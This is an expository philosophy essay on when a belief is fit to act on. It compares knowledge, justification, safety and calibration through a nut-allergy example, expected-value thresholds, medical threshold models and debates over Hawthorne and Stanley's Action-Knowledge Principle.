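# When a belief is fit to act on: knowledge, justification, safety and calibration

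## What acting on a belief means, and which properties are in dispute

To act on a belief is to treat the proposition believed as a reason for choosing one option over another. Someone who gets up from the table at half past ten because they believe the last train leaves at eleven is acting on that belief. Philosophers disagree about what a belief must have before acting on it is proper. Many say it must be knowledge. Others require only justification, some care most about whether the belief could easily have been false, and a long tradition in decision theory uses degrees of confidence instead of outright belief. An epistemic norm of action states what standing a proposition must have for a person before it is proper to treat it as a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the form common in the literature, which permits a person to do something only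 if they know the relevant proposition. Some philosophers strengthen "only if" to "if and only if", so that knowing is also enough.

A waiter tells two diners, Ann and Ben, that a dish has no nuts, and neither knows anything else about the kitchen. Ann merely dislikes nuts and will order something else if the waiter is wrong. Ben has a severe allergy and may die. Most people would be more comfortable with Ann eating the dish than with Ben eating it, but since the two have the same evidence, it isn't obvious which property of a belief could explain the difference.

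Similar examples have been published. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) imagine a peanut butter and an almond butter sandwich that look alike. Hannah has told Sarah which is which. Sarah gladly hands the almond one to a friend without allergies, but she gives her nephew, whom peanuts would kill, a tuna sandwich instead. *Testing What's at Stake*, by Croce and Poenicke, describes a vignette that Sripada and Stanley wrote for an experiment in 2012. A woman at a Mongolian restaurant has an allergy to pine nuts, either slight or severe. She eats because the menu mentions no nuts, although something on her noodles looks like nuts and her sister has warned her that such dishes often come with them. Ann and Ben's case is simpler because they have no evidence against what the waiter said.

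### Belief, credence and reasons

Belief in this debate means outright belief. Ben believes outright that the dish has no nuts if he takes the question as settled, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes as something closer to commitment, or to being sure, than to fairly high confidence. Credence is his degree of confidence, a number from 0 to 1. The difference shows when the proposition turns out false. If Ben believed that there were no nuts and there were some, he was wrong about the nuts. If he only gave "no nuts" a credence of 0.99, he can fairly reply that he never took a stand on it and had allowed for the other possibility all along. (Ross and Schroeder take this point from Fantl and McGrath and then turn it against any view on which believing just is having a high enough credence.)

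Philosophers disagree about what belief is for, given that we also have credences. MacFarlane (2023) lists the current answers in *Belief*. Radical Bayesians, who describe a rational mind entirely by its credences, think belief has no use. More moderate Bayesians think it simplifies decisions, and epistemologists tend to think it supplies the premises of practical reasoning. MacFarlane himself thinks it helps people coordinate.

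Credence also needs keeping apart from epistemic probability, which is how probable a proposition is given a person's evidence, whatever that person's actual confidence. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, give the case of a walker at a fork who has asked five people the way to a restaurant, three of whom pointed left. The epistemic probability that it lies to the left might then be 0.6. If the walker is in a sanguine mood his credence may be 0.9, but his mood adds nothing to his evidence. (Hawthorne and Stanley tie epistemic probability to what a person knows. On the more familiar reading it depends on the person's evidence, and the two coincide if one's evidence just is one's knowledge.)

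Treating a proposition as a reason is closely related to treating it as true in practical reasoning, which Ross and Schroeder define precisely. On their account, a person treats a proposition as true when she evaluates her options by the same procedure she would use on the supposition that it is true. Ann compares the dish with the soup on taste and price, without considering the chance of nuts, so she is treating "no nuts" as true. If she picks the dish because it has no nuts, she is also treating "no nuts" as a reason.

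This differs from merely *acting as if* the proposition were true, which means choosing whatever would be best if it were. Ross and Schroeder illustrate the difference with Renzo, who has to return a DVD within twenty minutes. The express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. The other train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he also pays a $5 fine. His expected cost is $3 by the express and $4.50 by the other, so he takes the express. In calculating this way, he treats it as true that the scanner will accept his ticket. Suppose he instead allows a 0.0001 chance that the scanner rejects it and he has to pay the fare twice. The expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he still takes the express. He acts the same way both times, but he treats "the scanner will accept my ticket" as true in the first calculation and as extremely probable in the second.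 Ross and Schroeder think that people with limited time and limited minds constantly have to reason in the first way, because they would never finish deciding if they considered every possibility.

Ben could end up eating in two ways. He can disregard the chance of nuts, in which case he acts on the belief that there are none. Or he can consider the chance and judge it small enough, in which case his reason is a different proposition, that nuts are very unlikely. The two can also lead to different behaviour. In Hawthorne and Stanley's example, someone who thinks rain quite probable takes an umbrella on his walk, but he would have cancelled the walk if he had believed that it would rain.

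Trivial cases are excluded by considering only choices that depend on the proposition in question. In Hawthorne and Stanley's sense, a choice depends on a proposition when the best option if the proposition is true differs from the best option if it is false. Ann's and Ben's choices both depend on whether the dish has nuts. A friend at the same table eats anything, so the waiter's remark is irrelevant to her choice even if she knows it to be true.

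### The right act, the proper reason and the blameless person

"Was Ben right to eat?" runs together three questions which can have different answers.

One question is whether eating was the right act, meaning the option with the highest expected value given the epistemic probabilities. A person's action threshold is the lowest probability of "no nuts" at which eating has a higher expected value than the alternative. Ben's threshold is far above Ann's, so the same answer from the waiter can make eating right for her and wrong for him. The outcome does not change whether the act was right. If Ben eats after a mumbled "should be fine", he does the wrong thing even if the plate happens to be free of nuts.

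Another disputed property is whether the person acted for a proper reason. In an example from Hawthorne and Stanley, you hold a lottery ticket with an expected return of two dollars, and somebody offers you five. You should sell, but if you do so on the grounds that the ticket will lose, you have done the right thing for a reason you weren't entitled to, even if the ticket does lose. The proper reason is that five dollars is more than the ticket is worth. They also describe a surgeon who performs an operation that is well worth the risk, but who reasons that the patient will not die. The operation is the right choice, but the reasoning is bad and could do harm elsewhere, because a surgeon who has ruled out the patient's death has no reason to keep extra blood ready.

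The last question is whether Ben is to blame. Someone who breaks a norm may have an excuse, which removes the blame but doesn't make the act comply with the norm. Hawthorne and Stanley give the example of a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. They think he is negligent on the face of it, even if the needle turns out to be clean. He may have an excuse if nobody could expect him to realise that he didn't know, but he has none if he was aware that he didn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics in the parallel debate about assertion who object that separating excuse from compliance multiplies the senses in which an act can be proper.

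Suppose the waiter and the chef both say that the dish has no nuts, and a printed allergen sheet lists none. This evidence puts the probability that it is nut-free above Ben's threshold, but a supplier has mislabelled the flour, and Ben eats and falls ill. Eating was the right act on the evidence he had, and hardly anyone would blame him. People can agree on both points and still disagree about the norm, and so about whether "there are no nuts in it" was a proper reason. If the norm requires knowledge, it was not, because nobody can know what is false, and Ben has only an excuse. His reason was proper, with nothing to excuse, if the norm requires only justified belief.

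### What the waiter's claim might have going for it

The waiter's claim is true if the dish contains no nuts, even if nobody can show it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a coin lands heads in an empty room, it is true that it landed heads, even though nobody saw it.

One view is that a diner needs only a true belief. The classic statement of this view is in Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Either man will lead his companions to Larissa, so Socrates concludes that true opinion is "as good a guide to rightness of action as knowledge". Meno then reasonably wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more. Similarly, if the dish contains no nuts, Ben will come to no harm from nuts, whether he believed it was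 nut-free because of an allergen sheet or because of a dream. Anyone who thinks a belief must be more than true to be fit to act on therefore needs to argue for that further requirement.

Socrates argues that knowledge is better than true opinion because it lasts. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are as useful as one could want while they stay, but they don't stay long until a person works out why they are true, and then they become knowledge. If Ben believes the truth because of a dream, he will lose his belief as soon as a friend points at something crunchy. In *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, Dutant (2012) instead denies that knowing something is better than merely having a true belief about it. He thinks the contrary idea confuses expected value with value proper. That distinction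 matters to Ben because he has to choose before he finds out whether the waiter is right, so he has to go by something other than the truth itself.

Justification is the support that makes a belief reasonable to hold. A false belief can be justified, as Ben's was when the supplier mislabelled the flour. Philosophers disagree about where the support comes from. Internalists count only things within the person's mind, such as the evidence she has, while externalists also count outside facts, such as whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true ones. A person can also have good support for a belief but hold it for a bad reason, as Ben would if he had read the allergen sheet but believed the dish was free of nuts because of his horoscope.

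Knowledge requires truth, and the traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) refutes that definition with a counterexample. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he doesn't have knowledge, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he has never counted them.

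Philosophers now use "Gettier case" for any case in which a belief is justified but true only by luck, and most of them deny that such a belief is knowledge. Such cases are much older than the name. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described someone who mistakes a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, finds water under a rock. The waiter can be in the same position. Say he has read the recipe card, which lists no nuts, and has every reason to think that the chef follows it. This morning the chef stopped following the card and began thickening the sauce with ground almonds. The almonds ran out just before Ben's order, so his plate has none. The waiter's claim is well supported, but it is true only by luck.

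One natural way to describe the problem is that the waiter could easily have been mistaken. A belief is safe when, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. (Safety in this sense has nothing to do with preventing harm.) Ernest Sosa proposed a condition of this kind in 1999, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* also discusses versions from Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. The usual formulation is that the belief is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it, so whether a belief is safe depends heavily on which situations count as nearby. With a few more almonds in the jar, the waiter would have said the same thing and been wrong, so his belief is not safe. It would be safe in a kitchen that never has nuts. The definition does not require Ben or the waiter to be able to tell which kind of kitchen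 it is.

A method's reliability is the share of the beliefs or answers it produces that are true. Suppose the waiter has answered 200 questions about ingredients from the recipe cards and got 196 right. His method is 98 per cent reliable, on the morning of the almonds as on any other, so a reliable method can produce an unsafe belief. The figure also depends on how one describes the method. Ben's method could be described as "asking this waiter", which might be 98 per cent reliable, or as "asking waiters", which might be much less reliable.

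Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency of truth. If the waiter says "I'm 80 per cent sure" about fifty dishes over a year, he is calibrated at that level when he is right about forty of them. Calibration belongs to a body of beliefs, whereas truth, justification, knowledge and safety can all belong to a single belief, and reliability belongs to the method that produced it. Whether or not Ben's dish contains nuts, that result on its own wouldn't show that "80 per cent" was the wrong thing to say. To find out whether the waiter is calibrated, Ben would need the record of the other forty-nine dishes.

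## How probable a belief must be before acting on it pays

Ann and Ben hear the same answer from the same waiter, so "the dish has no nuts" is equally probable for both of them, but they stand to gain and lose different things by eating it. To work out how probable "no nuts" must be before eating is the better choice, each of them has to list the options and judge how well each option would turn out with and without nuts in the dish.

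Suppose at first that there are only two options, the dish and a soup that is certainly harmless. Let p be the proposition that the dish has no nuts, and let q be the epistemic probability of p. G is how much better the diner does with the dish than with the soup if p is true, and L is how much worse if p is false. Since both numbers compare the dish with the soup, the soup has a value of 0.

The diner gains G with probability q and loses L with probability 1 − q, so the expected value of eating is qG − (1 − q)L. Eating beats the soup when this is more than 0, and the action threshold follows in a few steps:

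1. qG − (1 − q)L > 0
2. qG > (1 − q)L, adding (1 − q)L to both sides
3. qG > L − qL, multiplying out the bracket
4. q(L + G) > L, adding qL to both sides
5. q > L/(L + G), dividing by L + G

Suppose Ann would enjoy the dish 10 units more than the soup, but finding nuts in it would leave her 5 units worse off. Her threshold is 5/15, or about 0.33. Ben would enjoy the dish just as much, but nuts would leave him 100,000 units worse off, so his threshold is 100,000/100,010, or about 0.9999. If the waiter's word makes it 0.99 probable that the dish has no nuts, Ann can expect to gain 9.85 units by eating it (9.9 minus 0.05), while Ben can expect to lose about 990 (9.9 minus 1,000).

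The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. Eating is worth the risk when the odds, q/(1 − q), are greater than L/G, so Ann needs odds of 1 to 2 and Ben needs 10,000 to 1. The waiter's word gives 99 to 1. A larger loss therefore doesn't raise the threshold if the gain grows in proportion. If Ben were starving and had nothing else to eat, G would be enormous too, and he might reasonably eat on a much weaker assurance. If the soup is just as good as the dish, G is 0 and no probability below 1 makes the risk worth taking, even for Ann.

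Doctors use the same threshold for patients who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer. The benefit B is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, and the harm H is how much worse a healthy patient does with it. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which is the diners' formula with G and L renamed. When the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 per cent (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014, *How do physicians decide to treat*), so it can be right to treat someone for a disease they probably don't have. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain of lung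 cancer before they start chemotherapy.

The 2014 paper also reports a survey of 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians. In its cases of suspected pulmonary embolism, the researchers kept the probability of disease at 50 per cent and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat as the threshold rose. A model that added anticipated regret and other intuitive responses to expected utility fitted their choices better than expected utility alone, even though the researchers had told them the threshold in the first case. The survey was small and the patients were imaginary. It is also evidence about how doctors decide, which may differ from how they should decide.

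In the formula, L is Ben's loss *if there are nuts*, averaged over the reactions he could have, since he might escape with a rash. He shouldn't lower L further to reflect how unlikely nuts are, because q already covers that. The 2018 paper warns of a similar mistake with recurrent thrombosis, which doctors diagnose by finding a new clot. The clot is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so a doctor can count it once as the disease and again as the outcome. The paper's remedy is to take the patient's predisposition as certain and ask how high the risk of a new clot must be for treatment to be worthwhile. That threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the harm is as bad as a 2 per cent risk of a clot, and treatment prevents 80 per cent of clots, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 2.5 per cent.

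### Checking first

Ben doesn't have to choose between the dish and the soup straight away. Suppose that the chef can settle the matter by reading the packets, and that the wait costs either diner 1 unit. If there are no nuts, the diner eats and gains G. If there are some, the diner has the soup. Checking is therefore worth qG minus the cost. With "no nuts" at 0.99, the expected values are:

| | Eat at once | Check first | Order the soup |
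|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9.85 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Ben | −990.1 | 8.9 | 0 |

Ann should eat and Ben should ask the chef. A conclusive check is better than eating at once when the inconvenience of checking is less than (1 − q)L, the expected loss it prevents, and better than having the soup when the inconvenience is less than qG. If the inconvenience is 1, Ann should check when the probability of "no nuts" is between 0.1 and 0.8, and Ben should check when it is between 0.1 and 0.99999. Being able to check raises the probability needed to eat without checking from 0.33 to 0.8 for Ann and from 0.9999 to 0.99999 for Ben.

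In 1980, Pauker and colleagues described a medical model with the same structure, according to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (2020). Below a "test threshold" the disease is too unlikely to be worth investigating, and above a "treatment threshold" the doctor can treat without a test. Testing is worthwhile between the two.

An unreliable check may be worth nothing to Ben. Suppose the chef never raises a false alarm but overlooks nuts one time in ten when they are present. If he finds none, the probability of "no nuts" rises from 0.99 to about 0.999, still below the 0.9999 Ben needs. Ben would order the soup whatever the chef said, so he has no reason to pay for the answer. The check is worth its cost only if the chef overlooks nuts less than about nine times in a thousand.

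### Whether the choice depends on p at all

A choice between two options depends on p only if G and L are both positive. If Ann would prefer the soup even to a nut-free dish, G is negative and she should order the soup whatever p is. The friend who eats anything prefers the dish with or without nuts, so L is negative and she should order the dish whatever p is.

With more options, one compares the best option if p is true with the best option if p is false, so a new option can make a choice depend on p. For example, the friend has no reason to care about nuts until she thinks of taking a portion home for Ben. Some beliefs also matter to hardly any choice. Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, gives the example of his belief that Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon.

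Hawthorne and Stanley add the qualification that a proposition can be a reason for an option even when other reasons outweigh it so heavily that the choice doesn't depend on it. If Ann rejects the dish because it costs three times as much as the soup, the absence of nuts still counts in its favour.

### When one may simply assume that p

Ann will probably skip this arithmetic and just assume that the dish has no nuts. Locke (2015), in *Practical Certainty*, asks when it is rational to assume a proposition p in this way. Some philosophers answer that one must know p, and others that one must be justified in believing that one knows it. Locke answers that p must be practically certain, meaning that its actual epistemic probability differs from certainty only in ways that are irrelevant to the decision one faces.

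Ann's best option is to eat whether the probability that there are no nuts is 0.99 or 1, so she may assume that there are none. Ben may not assume this, because he should check at 0.99 but eat without checking at 1. This explains the difference between them without also claiming that high stakes change what a person knows.

A new option can also remove practical certainty. Suppose the waiter hesitates and the probability that the dish contains no nuts is only 0.7. If Ann can choose only between the dish and the soup, she should eat the dish, as she should if she were certain it had no nuts. Once the chef offers to check, checking is worth 6 to her and eating the dish at once is worth only 5.5, so she may no longer assume there are no nuts.

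Weatherson had to decide which options count for an earlier, closely related proposal about what belief is. Roughly, a person believes p when supposing that p is true would change none of her preferences. He imagines a bet on which he loses a penny if a statue stays still, but lives forever in paradise if random quantum effects make it wave at him. He would take the bet, but not on the supposition that the statue will stay still. If such bets counted, the proposal would imply that he doesn't believe the statue will stay still. He therefore counts only options that are really open to a person and that she takes seriously when deliberating. Locke's view needs a limit of this kind, because without one almost nothing would be practically certain.

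Beddor's *Certainty in Action* (2020) raises a more serious objection to views on which someone may assume p whenever being certain of p wouldn't change which action is best. On Mindy's evidence, the probability of snow tomorrow is 0.01. She is offered a bet that pays $1,000,000 if it snows and costs her a penny if it doesn't. She should take the bet, because its expected value is about $10,000, and she should also take it if she were certain of snow. These views therefore let her assume that it will snow, although it almost certainly won't. Beddor thinks she should bet because of the 1 per cent chance and the size of the prize, without relying on the premise that it will snow.

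Locke could add that p must also be highly probable. That would handle the snow case, but not Hawthorne and Stanley's lottery ticket, which is worth two dollars and for which somebody offers five. If its value comes from a tiny chance of a large prize, the ticket will very probably lose. Selling is best at that probability and would also be best if losing were certain, so on this test the owner may assume that the ticket will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley reject this reasoning. Locke could accept the result, arguing that the assumption does no harm in this decision. A stricter test, on which certainty must not change the expected values, would rule out the assumption about the ticket, but it would also rule out Ann's assumption, because certainty would raise her expected gain from 9.85 to 10.

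### Whether the calculation is all anyone needs

A decision theorist may reply that nobody has to assume anything. Ben can keep the 0.99, compare the expected values and choose the best option without asking what he knows. This view explains some of the cases that philosophers cite for a knowledge norm. Hawthorne and Stanley describe someone with a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize, who sells it for a cent because "I will lose". They find the reasoning absurd, and think the most natural explanation is that the owner doesn't know that the ticket will lose. But the threshold also explains the absurdity. By selling, the owner gains a cent if the ticket loses and gives up $4,999.99 if it wins, so selling is worth it only if the probability of losing is above 0.999998, and here it is 0.9999.

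Ben still has to get a value for q from outside the calculation, and the result is no more reliable than that value. A small error in q can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. He can't feel the difference between probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.99995, yet he would expect to lose about 10 by eating at once if q were the first and to gain about 5 if it were the second.

He also has to decide whether q is his actual credence or the probability on his evidence. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss someone who knows they turned the coffee pot off but becomes a little anxious after leaving the house. If q is credence, enough anxiety could lower it to the point where it is right to go back and check. Hawthorne and Stanley think the anxiety is no reason to go back, though they would excuse a person who did.

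The obvious defence of credence is that people can act on their own confidence but may not realise how strongly their evidence supports something. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that people can also be unsure how confident they are. That weakens the defence but does not show that evidence is the better guide. A stronger objection is that if credence determined when to act, a glass of wine that raised Ben's confidence from 0.99 to 0.99999 would make it right for him to eat, although he had learned nothing about the kitchen.

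Using epistemic probability reopens the dispute about knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley give everything a person knows a probability of 1. If Ben knows that there are no nuts, then q is 1 and eating passes the threshold however large L is. Someone who thinks that knowledge can leave a small chance of error can use the same formula, but will put in a lower q and may get the opposite answer.

The fact that an option is best also doesn't settle what a person may treat as a reason for taking it. Hawthorne and Stanley's principle is about such reasons, as Logins stresses in *Knowledge, Practice, and Merit*. Another of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples is a choice between two contracts. The evidence makes some proposition 0.5 probable, and at that probability the first contract is better. This is a reason to sign the first contract, whether or not the signer is aware of it. But if the signer doesn't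 know that the probability is 0.5, it can't be *their* reason for signing. On this view, even a person who acts on a probability has to know either the probability or the facts it rests on.

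## Whether one must know something to act on it

In 2008, Hawthorne and Stanley proposed the Action-Knowledge Principle, which permits people to treat as reasons for acting only what they know. Under this principle, Ben may treat "there are no nuts in it" as a reason for eating only if he knows that there are none. The principle restricts what he may treat as a reason, so he can break it even when eating is the right choice. It states only a necessary condition, and whether knowledge is also sufficient is a separate dispute.

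They suggest the same standard for reasons for belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument from Littlejohn that the standards for belief and action have to match. Suppose a host has good evidence that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If belief required only justification but action required knowledge, he could properly conclude that he can make his guests another round but could not properly act on that conclusion, which seems absurd. The argument supports a single standard but doesn't show that the standard is knowledge.

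### How people criticise one another

Most of the evidence for the principle comes from how people ordinarily criticize each other's actions. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine Hannah and Sarah looking for a restaurant where they have a booking. Hannah follows a hunch that it is down a street on the left, but it isn't. Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. Similarly, a man drops his health insurance because he feels healthy, and his mother tells him he shouldn't have, since he doesn't know he won't fall ill.

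Conditional orders fit the same pattern. A guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. If the guard shoots on a baseless hunch, he is at fault even if the prisoner was escaping. A sous-chef has to take a cake out if it is done. He looks incompetent if he takes it out without knowing whether it is done, even if it turns out to be perfect. And a parent who lets a child play near a dog without knowing whether it bites can't escape a charge of negligence by saying that the dog didn't bite or that they felt very confident it wouldn't.

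These cases suggest that neither true belief nor confidence is enough to act on. They don't yet favour knowledge over justification, because nearly everyone in them lacks good evidence as well as knowledge. Hannah and the guard had only hunches, so someone who thinks that action requires justified belief would criticise them too.

Hawthorne and Stanley reply that English speakers criticise one another with the word "know" and hardly ever with "justified belief", which would be surprising if justification were the basic standard. In a 2007 blog post, *Should one act only upon what one knows?*, Schwarz doubts that this usage shows that knowledge is the standard. Stanley argued in the comments that decision theory can't explain why people use "know" to assess actions. Schwarz answered that when we judge an action we usually also judge the beliefs behind it, and that "know" is a handy way to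 convey that somebody had good evidence. If he is right, Sarah would say "you didn't know" whichever standard she had in mind.

One of Hawthorne and Stanley's cases separates knowledge from justified belief as standards for action. A soldier, Mordechai, goes missing in a war. His wife waits five years, reasonably assumes he is dead, and remarries. When he returns from captivity, he complains that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing he had died. Hawthorne and Stanley think he can reasonably refuse to accept her justified belief even as an excuse.

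Logins quotes a version by Gerken (2011) in which her evidence is much better. The military has told her that the enemy takes no prisoners, no missing soldier has ever come back, and the survivors of Mordechai's squad describe his disappearance in a way that seems to leave only one explanation. The couple had also agreed that she must remarry if he died, and she has to do it quickly or not at all. If he returns now, his dismay is understandable, but it is hard to find fault with her reasoning. She lacks knowledge in both versions, so lack of knowledge can't be what makes his complaint stronger in the first. The strength of her evidence and the cost of waiting could explain it. (Gerken changes several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them matters most.)

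### The lottery ticket

Expected value is enough to show that selling the ticket for one cent is a mistake in the lottery case, although this case looks more promising because the owner has excellent evidence that the ticket will lose. The ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000, so it is worth 50 cents, and an owner who sells it for one cent because "I will lose" gives up 49 cents in expected value. The chance of losing is 0.9999, but it would have to be above 0.999998 to justify the sale.

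Hawthorne and Stanley's own explanation is similar. Since they give known propositions a probability of 1, they say that selling the ticket for next to nothing would require a probability of losing of 1 or extremely close to it, and that the only ready way to get such a probability would be to know that the ticket will lose. Someone who rejects the principle can agree that selling would require such a high probability without agreeing that one would need knowledge to get it. The same reply applies to their example of a driver who turns down very cheap insurance for a trip to Syracuse because "I will not get into an accident".

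The two explanations have different implications if the lottery is bigger. With a million tickets and the same prize, a ticket is worth half a cent and its chance of losing is 0.999999. Selling it for a cent is now the right thing to do, yet "I will lose" seems no better as a reason than it was before. Hawthorne and Stanley's case in which somebody offers $5 for a ticket worth $2 works the same way. They can use decision theory to explain why the owner should sell, and still object to the owner's reason. These cases are much better evidence for their principle than the original one-cent sale.

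A bad reason for the right act can still do harm by leading to bad choices later. Suppose the buyer changes his mind. An owner who was selling on the grounds that the ticket will lose now has good reason to throw it away, while one who was selling because $5 is more than $2 will keep it and look for another buyer. The first owner has settled a question that later choices depend on, like the surgeon who keeps no extra blood after ruling out the patient's death.

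Simply requiring p to be very probable before treating it as settled doesn't seem to work. We usually accept that Ann can learn from a waiter that a dish has no nuts, although waiters are surely wrong more often than one time in 10,000. But few people would say that the ticket's owner knows it will lose. A rule that requires knowledge can permit Ann's assumption and forbid the owner's, but no cut-off on probability can do both.

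### Acting on a probability

People often have to act without knowing the thing that matters most to them. Hawthorne and Stanley credit Stephen Schiffer with the objection that this can be perfectly rational. A driver comes to a fork, thinks it somewhat more likely that the restaurant is to the left, and can't phone or check a map. She should go left, though she doesn't know the restaurant is there. Schwarz adds the case of Alexandre, who has sat in a café for hours and doubts that Veronique will ever come, but wants to meet her so much that waiting longer is worthwhile.

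The reply is that the driver can properly go left because the restaurant is *more likely* to be there, though not because it *is* there. She must know that it is more likely, and she may need to know something fairly specific about how likely it is. To have a good reason for carrying an umbrella, for example, one must know that rain is likely enough to make carrying one worth the trouble, not just that there is some chance of rain.

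This reply seems to undercut Sarah's complaint, because if Hannah could have acted on "it is probably on the left", it is unclear why it matters that she didn't know where the restaurant was. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that knowing something is likely often doesn't support an act that knowing it is true would support, since it may be better to stop and ask for directions. They add that in everyday life a person who doesn't know where a restaurant is seldom has evidence that makes any one location almost certain. Both points are plausible, but on this account Sarah is complaining that the probability was too low to justify walking on without asking, and a decision theorist could make the same complaint.

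David Chalmers raised a different worry with Hawthorne and Stanley. A driver who knows where the restaurant is acts on a fact about the world, while a driver who knows only that it is probably on the left seems to act on a fact about her own state of knowledge. They reply that the second driver could instead act on the facts that make that location probable, such as that three of the five people she asked pointed left. The reply also covers animals and small children, if they can act for reasons without having the concept of probability.

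Schwarz gives an example in which the reason has to be weakened further. Mary is looking for Fred in a park. She sees his friend Ted off to the left and turns that way, because Fred is often with Ted. If the man is actually a stranger who looks exactly like Ted, turning left was still sensible, but Mary didn't know that Ted was there. Her reason then has to be something weaker, in the end perhaps only that it looks to her as if Ted is there. Schwarz thinks the principle is no longer very interesting then, because her evidence alone explains why turning left was sensible. How things look to her also doesn't settle where Fred is likely to be, which depends on what else she believes.

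Cresto (2010), in *On Reasons and Epistemic Rationality*, sets the general principle aside and questions only the demand that people know a probability claim before they use it as a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that demand might be too strong because someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 may take an umbrella without being able to tell that her credence is 0.7. She may not even believe that rain is more likely than not, and she can't know what she doesn't believe.

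Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a woman who grabs an umbrella while rushing out of the house, with no time to find out how likely rain is. They say that she breaks the norm for an understandable reason. They compare her to a man with inconsistent beliefs who has to fight off an axe-murderer. He is right to deal with the attacker first, but his inconsistency is still a failure of rationality. But inconsistent beliefs are faulty on anybody's view, whereas if the woman's confidence in rain happens to fit her evidence, it is hard to say what she has done wrong without assuming the norm.

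Close calls cause a similar difficulty. Ben needs a probability above 0.9999, and he can't tell 0.9998 from 0.99995. If his evidence makes "no nuts" 0.99995 probable, the dish is a better choice than the soup, but he doesn't know that the probability is high enough. Hawthorne and Stanley can say that he may eat the dish because he knows that the waiter, the chef and the allergen sheet all agree. He then has a proper reason but can't tell that it is sufficient.

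Other philosophers have tried to include both knowledge and probability. Sarah Moss holds that a credence can itself be knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If so, the woman with the umbrella needs no separate belief about how likely rain is, and her credence of 0.7 may itself meet the standard. Moss must then explain what makes a credence of 0.7 knowledge, given that it will either rain or not. Weisberg (2013) argues in *Knowledge in Action* that knowledge and probability both have a role in practical reasoning. Roughly, a person may know that it might rain, and her credence then determines how much weight to give that possibility.

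Weatherson instead uses knowledge to determine what goes into the decision table. Ben's calculation had a column for a soup that was certainly harmless, and nobody worked out the chance that it was poisoned. Every expected value calculation takes some things for granted in this way, so a decision theorist needs an account of what a person may take for granted.

### Reasonable beliefs that fall short of knowledge

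Knowledge of probabilities doesn't explain cases where someone acts on a plain belief that is reasonable but isn't knowledge. Logins quotes Jessica Brown's example of a woman who leaves her office at noon to meet her partner for lunch at one. She has checked the railway's website and correctly believes that there is an express at 12.20. But a hacker had replaced all the timetables with last season's, which happen to list the same train. This is a Gettier case, so she doesn't know that the train is running, yet it still seems entirely proper for her to rely on her belief.

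Hawthorne and Stanley reply that she has an excuse. She had every reason to think she knew, so nobody should blame her, but she still broke the norm. They think her need for an excuse is evidence that there was a norm to break.

Stanley and Schwarz argued about whether one must know something to act on it, each using an example about baking a cake. In Stanley's example, a broken kitchen timer gives you excellent but misleading evidence that the cake is done, and you take it out half-baked. Nobody congratulates you, and it is natural to say that you shouldn't have taken it out unless you knew it was done. He thinks we likewise excuse, but don't praise, a judge who condemns an innocent man on misleading evidence. In Schwarz's example, the timer is also broken, but a rare bird outside makes a noise just like the alarm, and you take the cake out when it really is done. Schwarz asks whether anyone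 would criticise you. Stanley answers that we would all be too busy eating to do so, but that you have clearly violated a norm.

The joke is good, but it leaves the principle with little evidence. The case for the principle began with criticisms that people actually make, whereas here Stanley has to explain why nobody makes one. His own cake example is a less clear test because the cake came out badly. As Schwarz points out, we don't praise people for half-baked cakes or the deaths of innocent people, even if they acted on knowledge. The bird case has no bad outcome, and there we are much less inclined to find fault.

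Logins collects objections to the claim that the woman merely has an excuse. Many critics say she needs no excuse, because her decision to leave for the station was as good as that of any traveller who had checked a website that hadn't been hacked. They also object that the claim makes her reasoning look no better than that of a mentally ill man who bricks up his windows against aliens, since he too acts on something he doesn't know and has an excuse.

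Gerken adds that people act on less than knowledge so often that the principle's defenders risk "multiplying excuses beyond plausibility". This is the weakest of the complaints, because a norm can be genuine even if people often break it. He also argues that defenders struggle to explain what excuses the woman, and this is harder to answer. If she is excused because her belief was well supported, then justification sets the standard that knowledge was meant to set. If she is excused because she reasonably believed that she knew, the excuse depends on a belief about her own knowledge, which many ordinary people lack when they act sensibly. Gerken thinks an excuse based on duty, such as having done all one was obliged to do, would put an implausibly strong constraint on rational action.

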